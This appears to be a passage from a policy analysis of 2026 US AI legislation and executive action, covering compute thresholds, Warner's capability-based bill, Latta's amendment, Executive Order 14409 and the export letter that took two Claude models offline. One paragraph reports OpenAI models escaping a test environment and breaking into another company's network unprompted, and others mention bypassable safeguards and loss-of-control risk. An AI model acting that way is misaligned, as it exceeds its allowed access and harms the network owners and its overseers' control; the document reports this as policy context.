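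The supercomputer export controls of the 1990s show why the power to raise a threshold may not be enough. Repeated increases did not keep the limit useful once buyers could link many ordinary machines to do the work of one supercomputer, because the speed of a single machine was no longer a good guide to what buyers could do. An AI law could have the same problem if groups of small models, or models that think for longer, came to matter more than single large training runs. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could not respond by changing the unit. California's Department of Technology could recommend a new unit, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

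The comparison with export controls is limited because crossing SB 53's threshold has milder consequences, so lawmakers can tolerate a cruder one. Export officials had to decide which machines could go to which countries, and an outdated limit blocked sales of ordinary computers. If SB 53 covers a harmless model, the developer has to publish documents but can still release the model.

### Compute as a first filter

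The best argument for the state laws is that they use compute only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommended. The threshold identifies a small group of developers early and with little effort, and those developers then examine their own models for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act also involves outside organisations and, in an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce. Each later stage can correct for mistakenly including Model A, at least by showing that the model needs few precautions.

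The later stages cannot correct the mistake of leaving out Model B, because nobody examines a model that the filter has removed. The EU partly solves this problem by letting the Commission designate general-purpose models below its threshold. The American laws include no such power. Maldonado recommends that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, and to update it regularly. Officials could use capability tests alongside the compute threshold to add dangerous models below it, but they would first need a way to find those models.

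### Regulating developers instead of models

Lawmakers could instead drop the model threshold and regulate companies that do a great deal of advanced AI development. Officials could then look at a company's accounts instead of estimating the compute behind each of its models. A company could not avoid the law by distilling its best model into a smaller one or by splitting its work among several models. The rules could also cover company-wide matters, such as protecting model weights, controlling the internal use of unreleased models and letting employees report dangers.

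None of the American laws goes this far, but several move in this direction. The three state laws assign heavier duties based on revenue. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and had also, in the previous 12 months, developed models with a total compute cost of more than $100 million. CSIS suggests that the $100 million threshold is an attempt to account for the many experiments that come before a cheap final training run such as DeepSeek-R1's.

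The FRONTIER Act relies most heavily on the size of the developer. A "large" frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Spending includes fine-tuning, security and evaluation as well as training. But a company must train a model using more than 10^26 operations before either category applies.

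Spending is a better guide to a laboratory's ambitions than revenue. A retailer can earn billions while training one unremarkable model. A new laboratory can spend billions of its investors' money before it sells anything, and SB 53 would not count it as large, however advanced its models were, because the law measures size by revenue. The laboratory would also avoid the heavier duties in the FRONTIER Act, which apply only to developers that meet both a spending and a revenue threshold. Congress could fix this by making either threshold sufficient.

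A rule based on developers would still miss Model B if a small company or a university built it, since the model cost only about $350,000 in compute. It would probably also miss the builder of Model C, who used other people's models and may have spent little on development. Lowering the spending threshold enough to reach them would also cover thousands of harmless projects. A developer-based law suits dangers from the largest laboratories, including dangers from models they have not released. For small models with one hazardous skill, lawmakers would need a separate rule based on that skill.

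## The Warner bill, which has no compute threshold

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or S.5061, in July 2026. The bill defines frontier models only by what they could do. It has no compute threshold, minimum size or revenue test, so it could cover a small model with one hazardous skill as well as the largest general-purpose models. Providers of frontier models would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release.

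Sen. Mark Warner's office, in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), described the aim as mandatory secure testing for the country's most advanced models. The definition in section 3 of the bill is broader, because a model does not have to be advanced to meet it.

### The definition beside the 2023 order's

Section 3 of the bill defines a frontier model as any AI model, or system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to "national security, national economic security, or public health or safety". Most of this repeats the condition on harm in section 3(k) of the 2023 executive order, but the bill omits nearly all the rest of that provision.

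| | 2023 order, section 3(k) | Warner's bill, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What can qualify | An AI model | An AI model, or a system combining several |
| Training | Broad data, generally with self-supervision | No condition |
| Size | At least tens of billions of parameters | No condition |
| Range of uses | Wide | No condition |
| Modified versions | Count if the change is easy | Count |
| Interests at risk | Security, national economic security, national public health or safety | National security, national economic security, public health or safety |
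| Examples of harm | Three | None |
| Models with safeguards | Still count | No mention |

Under the bill, the developer of a model with 1 billion parameters would have to consider whether the model was dangerous, which the order would not require because the model is too small to meet its condition on size.

The bill's omission of the word "easily" matters most. Given enough money and data, someone could train almost any capable language model to do something hazardous. The word "easily" set some limit in the order, though the order never specified how cheap or simple the change had to be. A judge would probably read a limit into the bill too, since it would otherwise cover nearly every language model, but nothing in the text indicates where that limit would be.

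The order's three examples concerned weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. Judges often use examples to interpret general phrases. Without them, a serious risk to national economic security could mean an attack on the banking system, a model that manipulates share prices or software that replaces many office workers. Warner may not have had layoffs in mind here, since his wider legislative package deals with job losses in other bills, including one for a retraining fund, but the definition does not exclude layoffs.

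The changes to the list of interests are smaller. The order and the 2001 infrastructure law both put "national" before "public health", but the bill leaves it out. Using a model to poison one city's water might therefore meet the bill's wording even if it didn't affect the country as a whole.

The bill also omits the order's sentence on safeguards, so a developer could argue that a model trained to refuse hazardous requests does not "exhibit" hazardous performance. That argument would probably fail, because the bill counts what a model could do after modification, and other people can often train a model to stop refusing.

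The only real addition is the reference to systems, which would cover a builder who connects several models into something more dangerous than any of them alone. A builder who ran a hundred copies of one model might still argue that the system did not combine "multiple" models.

### The AI Risk Board

The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within 90 days of the bill becoming law, to work out what "high levels of performance" means. The board would be part of NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST, the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA would each choose at least one member, and the secretary would add outside experts, some of them from AI companies.

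The Board would develop a process for technical evaluations to determine which capabilities, alone or in combination, amount to high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to the three interests. For hacking, evaluators might test models on simulated company networks and decide what share of the networks a model must break into for its performance to count as high. The Board would reassess its evaluations periodically, so it could replace a test that had become too easy, without waiting for Congress.

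The NSA and CISA can represent national security, and the Treasury can represent economic security, but no health agency chooses a member to represent public health. The secretary could appoint an epidemics specialist as one of the outside experts but would not have to.

Members would need Top Secret clearances, and the Board could meet in private to discuss classified information, software flaws or trade secrets. Some secrecy is sensible, since developers could use a published hacking test to decide what to train for or avoid. But if the standard were secret, a provider could not compare its model with it.

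The bill tells the Board to determine which capabilities count, but its definition of a frontier model does not mention the Board, so the Board's findings would not be decisive. At least in theory, a model could meet either the Board's standard or the definition without meeting the other. The Board would follow the procedures for federal advisory committees, which normally give advice rather than make binding rules. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would itself look for the best reading of "high levels of performance", and might treat the Board's work as useful evidence.

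Congress could settle most disputes about performance by making the Board's findings part of the definition, as the federal pesticide statute does with an agency's decisions about pests. Disputes about modification would remain, because the Board's task is to decide which capabilities are dangerous, not how much work someone can put into a model before it counts as a different model.

### Access, registration and fines

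The bill would require the provider of a frontier model to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to the model at least 21 days before releasing it commercially. This access includes the weights and all the software needed to run the model. The bill does not define "provider", so it is unclear whether the term covers only the company that trained a model or also one that adapts it and offers the result.

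The center would run a test-bed, a secure environment where outsiders could study the model. Operators of critical infrastructure and the companies that write their software could use it to learn how the model would affect their systems. A water utility could let Model C, the system of agents, search its pump controls for flaws and repair them before anyone else had the agents. This part of the bill comes closest to measuring impact in advance, because it tests a particular model against a particular target.

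The NSA would then share guidance, which the provider could ignore. A provider could release a model on the twenty-second day even if the tests had gone badly or the NSA had not finished them. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, calls the result of Warner's bill a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. It also notes that the bill has no process for resolving disagreements over test results and does not explain how companies would take part in a classified review.

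The guidance would cover threats to the models themselves and foreign actors' use of them to hack infrastructure, develop weapons or conduct surveillance. This is much narrower than the definition. If a model qualified because of some other risk to public health or the economy, the provider would have to hand it to an agency that the bill does not require to advise on that risk.

NIST would also run a registry, and providers would have to register each frontier model before release. NIST would write rules allowing providers to "contest the need for registering" a model and allowing the agency to remove models from the registry. The bill sets no deadline for deciding these disputes and no standard of proof, and it does not suspend the duty to give the NSA access while a dispute continues. A provider that won would have a good argument that it did not have to give the NSA access either, since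 both duties depend on the same definition, but the bill does not connect the two.

A developer contesting its classification under the EU AI Act at least knows that its model was classified because its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Warner's bill has no such threshold, so NIST and the provider would have to argue from the start about whether the model is dangerous.

#### The size of the fines

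If the director of NIST found that a provider had not given the required access, the director would notify the Attorney General. The minimum fine is $100,000 for each day the model is available without the NSA's guidance, and the bill sets no maximum. Four days of fines would exceed the $350,000 that Model B, the small biology model, cost in computing power. Ten days would reach $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows for a violation.

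The fine depends partly on how quickly the NSA produces its guidance, for which it has no deadline. If a provider released a model without giving the NSA access and handed it over a month later, the daily fine would run until the provider received the guidance. The bill's only stated fine is for failing to give access, so a provider that gave the NSA its model but forgot to register would not face a daily fine.

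Before starting a case, the Attorney General would have to notify the provider and allow it seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A company that runs its model on its own servers could do both in a day. The provider of an open-weight model could take down its own copy, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have it. Such a provider could be unable to comply if "withdrawn" is read strictly, although a judge might accept the removal of the official copy.

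### Whether a provider could know

Suppose a small company has built a model that helps programmers find bugs. The company must first decide whether finding bugs is a task that poses a serious risk to national security. The order's example about cyberattacks suggests it can be, but that example is not in the bill. The company must then judge whether its model's performance is "high", without knowing whether to compare it with a student, a professional or the best AI model available. Even if the model is mediocre, the company must consider whether someone could train it further on examples of successful attacks.

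The Board might eventually answer the question about performance, but the bill sets no deadline for the evaluations. Under section 3, providers must give access even if the evaluations are not ready. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, a provider planning a release on January 30 would have to give the NSA access by January 9. The Board would not have to exist until April 1 or meet until May 1.

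A lawyer advising the company would be working from the same text. King & Spalding advises developers near the threshold to document the basis for their decisions about coverage, and to treat technical assessment, legal classification and contact with the government as one continuing process. Large laboratories can do this because they already test their models for dangerous abilities, but a five-person company or a university group would find it much harder.

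Some of these providers would hand over their models to be safe, and others would assume the bill was meant for OpenAI. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy warned of the second reaction. Handing over models to be safe could also cause trouble, because the bill has no training or size conditions to limit the number of models. If even a small proportion of new language models went to the NSA, its staff would have to review each one within 21 days of receiving it, and could spend their time on harmless ones.

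The seven-day notice reduces the problem. A provider that had honestly misjudged its model would find out before the government took it to court, and could avoid a fine by withdrawing the model. The provider and its customers would still face an interruption. But the notice comes only after release, so a dangerous open-weight model would already be in circulation.

### The case for the design

Warner's bill addresses Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored small, specialised models. A developer could not escape Warner's definition by distilling a large model into a small one, splitting the work among several models or keeping a training run just below 10^26 operations.

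The definition should also stay useful for longer than a compute threshold or the order's condition on size, because it contains no number that can go out of date. If a dangerous small model appeared, Warner's Board could respond by revising its evaluations, whereas officials under the FRONTIER Act could not lower the compute threshold to cover it.

The need for a finished model to test is less of a problem for this bill than for rules about training, because the bill's main duties begin shortly before release. For the same reason, the bill does not cover models a company uses only internally. A laboratory could train a model that was excellent at hacking and let its own staff use it for a year without any obligation to the NSA, even though thieves might copy the weights during that time.

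Covering a harmless model would also have fairly mild consequences. The provider would lose up to three weeks and have to disclose the model to the government and register it. It would not need permission to release the model or have to follow the NSA's advice. Lawmakers can tolerate a vaguer definition when a mistake does so little harm, as they could with the government's 2013 list of infrastructure at greatest risk.

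Even so, three weeks can be a serious delay in a market where competitors release models every few months, and many companies would hesitate to give an intelligence agency a copy of their main asset. The uncertainty about who must comply also matters despite the mild consequences, because the minimum fine is severe for a small provider. Two changes would reduce that uncertainty without bringing back a compute threshold. Congress could restore the word "easily", preferably with a rough budget for the modification, and delay the access duty for each kind of hazard until the Board had published a standard for it. The second change would leave a period with no access duty at the start, and perhaps whenever a new kind of hazard appeared.

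### Sorting the three models

| | Does it meet the definition? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, the large general-purpose model | Probably, on a literal reading | How much further training counts as modifying it |
| Model B, the small biology model | Yes, if its one task poses a serious risk | How well it has to perform |
| Model C, the system of agents | Yes, as a system | Whether its builder releases it |

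Model B would finally count as a frontier model under this definition, because its one hazardous skill is enough. Its developer, perhaps a university laboratory, would have to recognise this on its own. Giving the weights to an agency that specialises in signals intelligence also might not be the best way to examine a biology model.

Model C also qualifies, whatever its individual models can do. Its builder would have to give the NSA access before offering the agents to customers. The duty would not apply if the builder kept the agents for its own use. A criminal group that assembled a similar system would not report it. The test-bed would be most useful for a commercial product that honest customers wanted and attackers could misuse.

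Model A is harder to exclude under the bill than under the order. It can't do anything that older public models can't, but the bill's definition doesn't require a comparison with them. A company that could pay for further training could probably make a model of Model A's size good at hacking or at planning laboratory work. If such training counts as modification, nearly every large general-purpose model qualifies, and the definition covers the same harmless models that a compute threshold would, plus many smaller ones.

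### Where the bill stands

The bill has made little progress. *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), its entry in the American Institute of Physics's list of science bills, shows no cosponsors. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs that committee. In July, King & Spalding thought the package unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Warner or another senator will have to reintroduce it.

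Warner had no more success with a second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board. On September 29, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would keep pressing for the bill, but expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 elections.

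### Latta's list of security risks

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, used a definition based on harm for a different purpose. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, so two AI companies that jointly delayed a dangerous model could face a lawsuit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Latta offered to a larger bill in June, would protect such agreements if they addressed a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". It would also protect companies that exchanged information about such a risk.

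The amendment defines that risk as the potential for AI to do at least one of six things:

- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure in a way reasonably likely to have a significant impact on security, national economic security, or national public health or safety
- substantially reduce the ability of its developer, its users or the government to control it
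- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a reasonable risk of any of the harms above
- fall into the hands of certain foreign adversaries, or be built by them, in a way that significantly threatens national security
- be vulnerable to theft, copying or tampering that would create a substantial risk of the first four or benefit those adversaries

Latta's text uses the three-part wording more precisely than Warner's. Under its second item, harm to the economy or public health counts only if it comes through damage to critical infrastructure, which ties the phrase to the purpose Congress wrote it for in 2001. Layoffs would not qualify, since they do not disrupt a power grid or a payment system. "Significant" is a lower bar than the original "debilitating", and "reasonably likely" at least gives some idea of the probability required.

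Models B and C would probably fit the first item, but Model A probably wouldn't, because "substantially" suggests that the AI must add something to what people could already do. The amendment would determine which conversations and agreements between companies are lawful, so a broad definition would permit more cooperation without imposing duties on more developers.

Vagueness would create a different problem for companies, which would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to deal with a covered risk. Before agreeing to delay a model, they would also have to notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission of the specific risk. The government could seek an injunction if it thought companies were using safety as an excuse to limit competition. The June 18, 2026 version was still a proposed amendment.

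### A bill that names the hazards

On September 18, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would also require developers to give the NSA full access to models before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The NSA would assess whether people could use the models to carry out cyberattacks or help develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

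Naming the hazards gives evaluators much more guidance than "public health or safety". An agency can design a hacking test without first deciding what national economic security means. Named hazards also suit the NSA better than Warner's broader wording. But a short list can miss a new danger, such as a model that evades its developer's control without attacking anyone, and Congress would then have to amend the list.

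Mills describes the bill as applying to the most powerful models. If that means the most powerful overall, the bill would not cover Model B, even though the bill names biological weapons. None of the year's proposed federal AI laws that Mills discusses, including this one, had reached a floor vote by September 20.

### The Senate negotiations

Senators with more influence over the schedule were working on another bill that autumn. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Cruz were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on the terms. Developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal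 court.

The bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, which Reuters said belonged to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Like the EU AI Act, it would cover models based on how they compare with the frontier, which would leave out Models B and C. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether they would measure "most advanced" by compute, tests or an official's judgement.

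The method for deciding which models are covered matters more in this bill than in Warner's. A provider whose model was covered by mistake would lose about three weeks under Warner's bill, but could lose the product under a bill that lets officials block releases. The negotiators could reduce this danger by setting a much stricter test for blocking a model than for examining one. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described one possible first step, in which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

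The senators also differed on which harms to cover and who should test for them. Cruz spoke of catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

On September 10, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, he described disputes over how far the bill should go in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). By September 29, the talks had stalled, and it was uncertain whether the senators could introduce anything before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

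Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework on October 7. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles for legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a federal role in testing as one of the framework's main ideas. Like the negotiators' terms, the framework was an outline for a law, not yet a bill.

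### Graded hazard levels

All these proposals define a category that a model or a risk either falls into or doesn't. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy paper with no named author, proposes a scale instead. The government would sort models into hazard levels and attach a set of safeguards to each level. The paper compares this to the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for work with pathogens.

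NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the levels together. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check them against real incidents. They would have six months to publish the levels and a plan for using them.

A scale would make borderline cases less important. Under Warner's bill, the same duties apply to a model just above the line as to one that could cause an epidemic, and none apply to a model just below it. With several levels, placing a model one level too high or too low would mean somewhat too much or too little protection. Model A might need only basic precautions, Model B strict controls on who could download it, and Model C limits on who could direct it at other people's networks. Health agencies, unlike the members of Warner's Board,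 would help set the levels. The scale covers economic harm only where it results from one of the three named dangers.

AI models are harder to classify than nuclear sites or pathogens, which weakens the comparison. Officials can classify a nuclear facility largely by the amount and type of radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. Biologists know a good deal about how familiar pathogens spread and whom they kill. The nearest measurable quantity for an AI model is its training compute, which predicts danger poorly, and a new model has no record of outbreaks or accidents. The agencies would still need tests to distinguish one level from the next.

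Officials would also have to find the models. The paper would place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities, to review safeguards while a model was being built. This would give officials earlier and better information than the Warner bill's 21-day provision, and would cover models that a company never released. But no examiner would be stationed at the university that built Model B, so someone would have to suspect the model before anyone could assign it a level.

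## The 2026 executive order and the export order against two Claude models

On June 2, 2026, a month before Senator Warner introduced his bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Like the bill, it provides for the National Security Agency (NSA) to access powerful models before their release, but developers take part voluntarily. The order covers only cyber risks, defining a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities exceed a classified threshold.

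Officials had until August 1 to set the threshold. By the end of June, the government had already issued an export order that led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide, and had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

### How the order works

Section 3 of the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The order contains no tests, scores or examples. Officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

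The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. Public release would come after the trusted-partner stage, and the order sets no limit on how long that stage can last.

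The order also treats these models as useful for defence. Section 2 directs the Department of Homeland Security, through CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

Section 3 does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers face no fine for staying out of the framework and have no way to appeal if they disagree with the NSA. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

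### One interest instead of three

The 2023 order and Warner's bill both list three interests, so an official applying either text would have to decide how much help with a pathogen or disruption to a stock exchange was serious enough. Hacking ability is much easier to test, because evaluators can use simulated networks and compare a model's results with those of earlier models and human experts. The NSA also knows far more about networks than about epidemics or labour markets.

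Basing the threshold on a single kind of ability also makes it easier to maintain. The director can raise it as ordinary models improve, or lower it if a weaker model turns out to be dangerous. Officials still have to judge the impact, because a test score does not measure how much damage an attacker could do. But they can do most of that once, when they choose the threshold, and then compare each new model's score with it.

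Some harm to the economy and public health still counts indirectly, since hackers can shut down payment systems and hospitals. The definition leaves out harm caused in other ways. A model that helped someone make a pathogen or nerve agent, manipulated share prices, or replaced office workers would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

The definition also leaves out what a model tends to do without instructions. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and broke into another company's network, although nobody had told them to. Five Democratic senators cited the incident in an August letter, which Sen. Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). A test of hacking ability might have shown that the models were capable of the break-in, but not necessarily that they would attempt it. The order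 would classify two models with the same score identically, even if one were much more likely to attempt a break-in unprompted.

Officials chose hacking in response to events at the time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the order to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. A definition written in response to the latest danger is likely to suit that danger well, but the next danger may have nothing to do with computer networks.

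### Who checks the NSA

The order explicitly makes the NSA director responsible for setting the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as also giving the director the final decision on whether each model meets the threshold. The federation objects that technical experts outside this process could not catch its errors. A developer could learn that its model had qualified without learning which test it had passed or whether the test was any good.

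The federation suggests adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and resources. The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government that funds them, so they might be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

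It also recommends that NIST, the federal standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order has none. Without them, a regional bank could not tell whether it was eligible for early access or why officials had chosen a competitor.

The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Developers that take part may face probing questions about their models' design and training data. The government would also collect sensitive details about many advanced models, which could attract spies and criminals.

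A secret threshold matters less when participation is voluntary. Under Warner's bill, a provider that misjudged its model could face heavy fines. Under the order, developers can ask whether their models meet the threshold, but they break no rule if they don't. The events of June made participation seem less voluntary.

### The letter of June 12

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before exporting Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 or giving any foreign person access to either model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the requirement applied worldwide and covered even foreign nationals working for Anthropic in the United States.

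Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because it privately informs one company that it needs a license for certain transactions. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department does not publish them, but Bloomberg obtained this one and published it on June 16.

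According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, a US company had warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the company was apparently Amazon. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other AI models shared them. If Anthropic was right, a rule based on those weaknesses should also have covered its competitors' models. Officials did not publish the evidence outsiders would need to judge Anthropic's claim.

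Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not mention. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

Transformer argues that officials wanted one anyway and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly good. Axios had quoted an official saying that the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

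That explanation concerned the government's defences as much as the model. An official who restricts a model until agencies have repaired their networks is judging risk, and can decide differently about the same model a month later. Under a threshold based only on hacking ability, the model's status would not change.

### Whether access is an export

The letter relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets officials place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate export regulation lets them require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent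 for using these grounds to cover every foreign person, whatever their country or plans.

Officials also had to treat the models as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule had applied to model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. According to Mayer Brown, the June letter would be the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

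The most doubtful step was treating access as an export. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and receives an answer without receiving the weights. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

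Export law treats some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law can treat this as sending it to the engineer's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat answering a prompt as disclosing the technology, because the department said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

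The department's best reply may be that customers can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories do this. But the export rules on disclosure to foreigners do not cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review concludes by analogy that the possibility of copying should not make access to a model an export.

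Under another theory, an answer would be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. Many of Fable 5's answers would clearly not qualify, and the letter restricted the models as a whole without naming any items they might help someone make.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the restrictions a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it had. If they do not, officials could send a similar letter to another company without knowing whether a judge would uphold it.

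### The withdrawal and the GPT-5.6 preview

Lutnick relaxed the restrictions in a second letter on June 26. He let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable until June 30, when the department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after the first letter.

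The senators wrote that the department and Anthropic had negotiated the resolution out of public view. They did not describe a technical fix. They also asked what legal authority officials had for any model changes they had demanded "formally or informally". Other developers therefore could not tell from the outcome whether the controls ended because Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, the government had repaired its systems, or officials had concluded that the weakness was minor.

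Also on June 26, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public. It had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" because the company had been planning an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

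OpenAI's launch broadly followed the order's voluntary scheme, with a government preview followed by a stage for trusted partners, although the framework did not yet exist. The company received no export letter, but it had seen Anthropic lose two products two weeks earlier. OpenAI's agreement therefore does not show what a developer would do if it felt free to refuse.

### Sorting the three models

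The order and the June letter would treat the three hypothetical models very differently. The order applies to models above a threshold of hacking ability, while a letter can restrict any product that officials name, if the legal theory behind it is sound.

| | Covered frontier model under the order? | Could officials restrict it with a letter like the one in June? |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, the large general-purpose model | Probably not, unless the threshold is low enough to include older public models | Yes in principle, but they would have little reason to |
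| Model B, the small biology model | No, because it has no cyber capability | Possibly, if they learned of it and considered it essential to national security |
| Model C, the system of agents | Unclear, because the order refers to models | Possibly for the builder's service; much harder for the open-weight models inside it |

Model A's developer would benefit most from the order's approach. Because the size of the training run is irrelevant, the developer does not have to explain why an enormous model is harmless. The developer can ask the government for an answer but cannot check it against a published score.

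Model B is excluded however dangerous its one skill is. The NSA could measure that skill only by going beyond the order's definition.

Model C's classification depends on whether officials test its models alone or as part of the system, and the order does not specify which. If officials designated one of these models, early access would achieve little, because anyone can already download it. The builder could still offer the government early access to the complete system, but nothing requires it to.

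A letter could cover a subscription service based on Model C, because its builder can cut off customers. Restricting the open-weight models would be much harder, because other people already have copies and the export rules exempt some widely available software.

### The framework nobody published

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August. CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released it. A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had received a copy or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

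Some secrecy makes sense for the tests, as it would under Warner's bill. Published tests could help developers avoid designation and show an adversary which weaknesses worried the NSA. These reasons apply less to the rest of the framework. Officials could publish the steps of the review, the criteria for trusted partners and how to dispute a decision without revealing the tests.

The senators asked for much of this in their August 4 letter, which Warner signed with Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff. They gave the administration 30 days to answer nine questions and offered to accept a classified annex. They asked what standards officials used to decide that a model was dangerous enough to restrict, whether independent experts could help with the tests, and how a company could present evidence or appeal.

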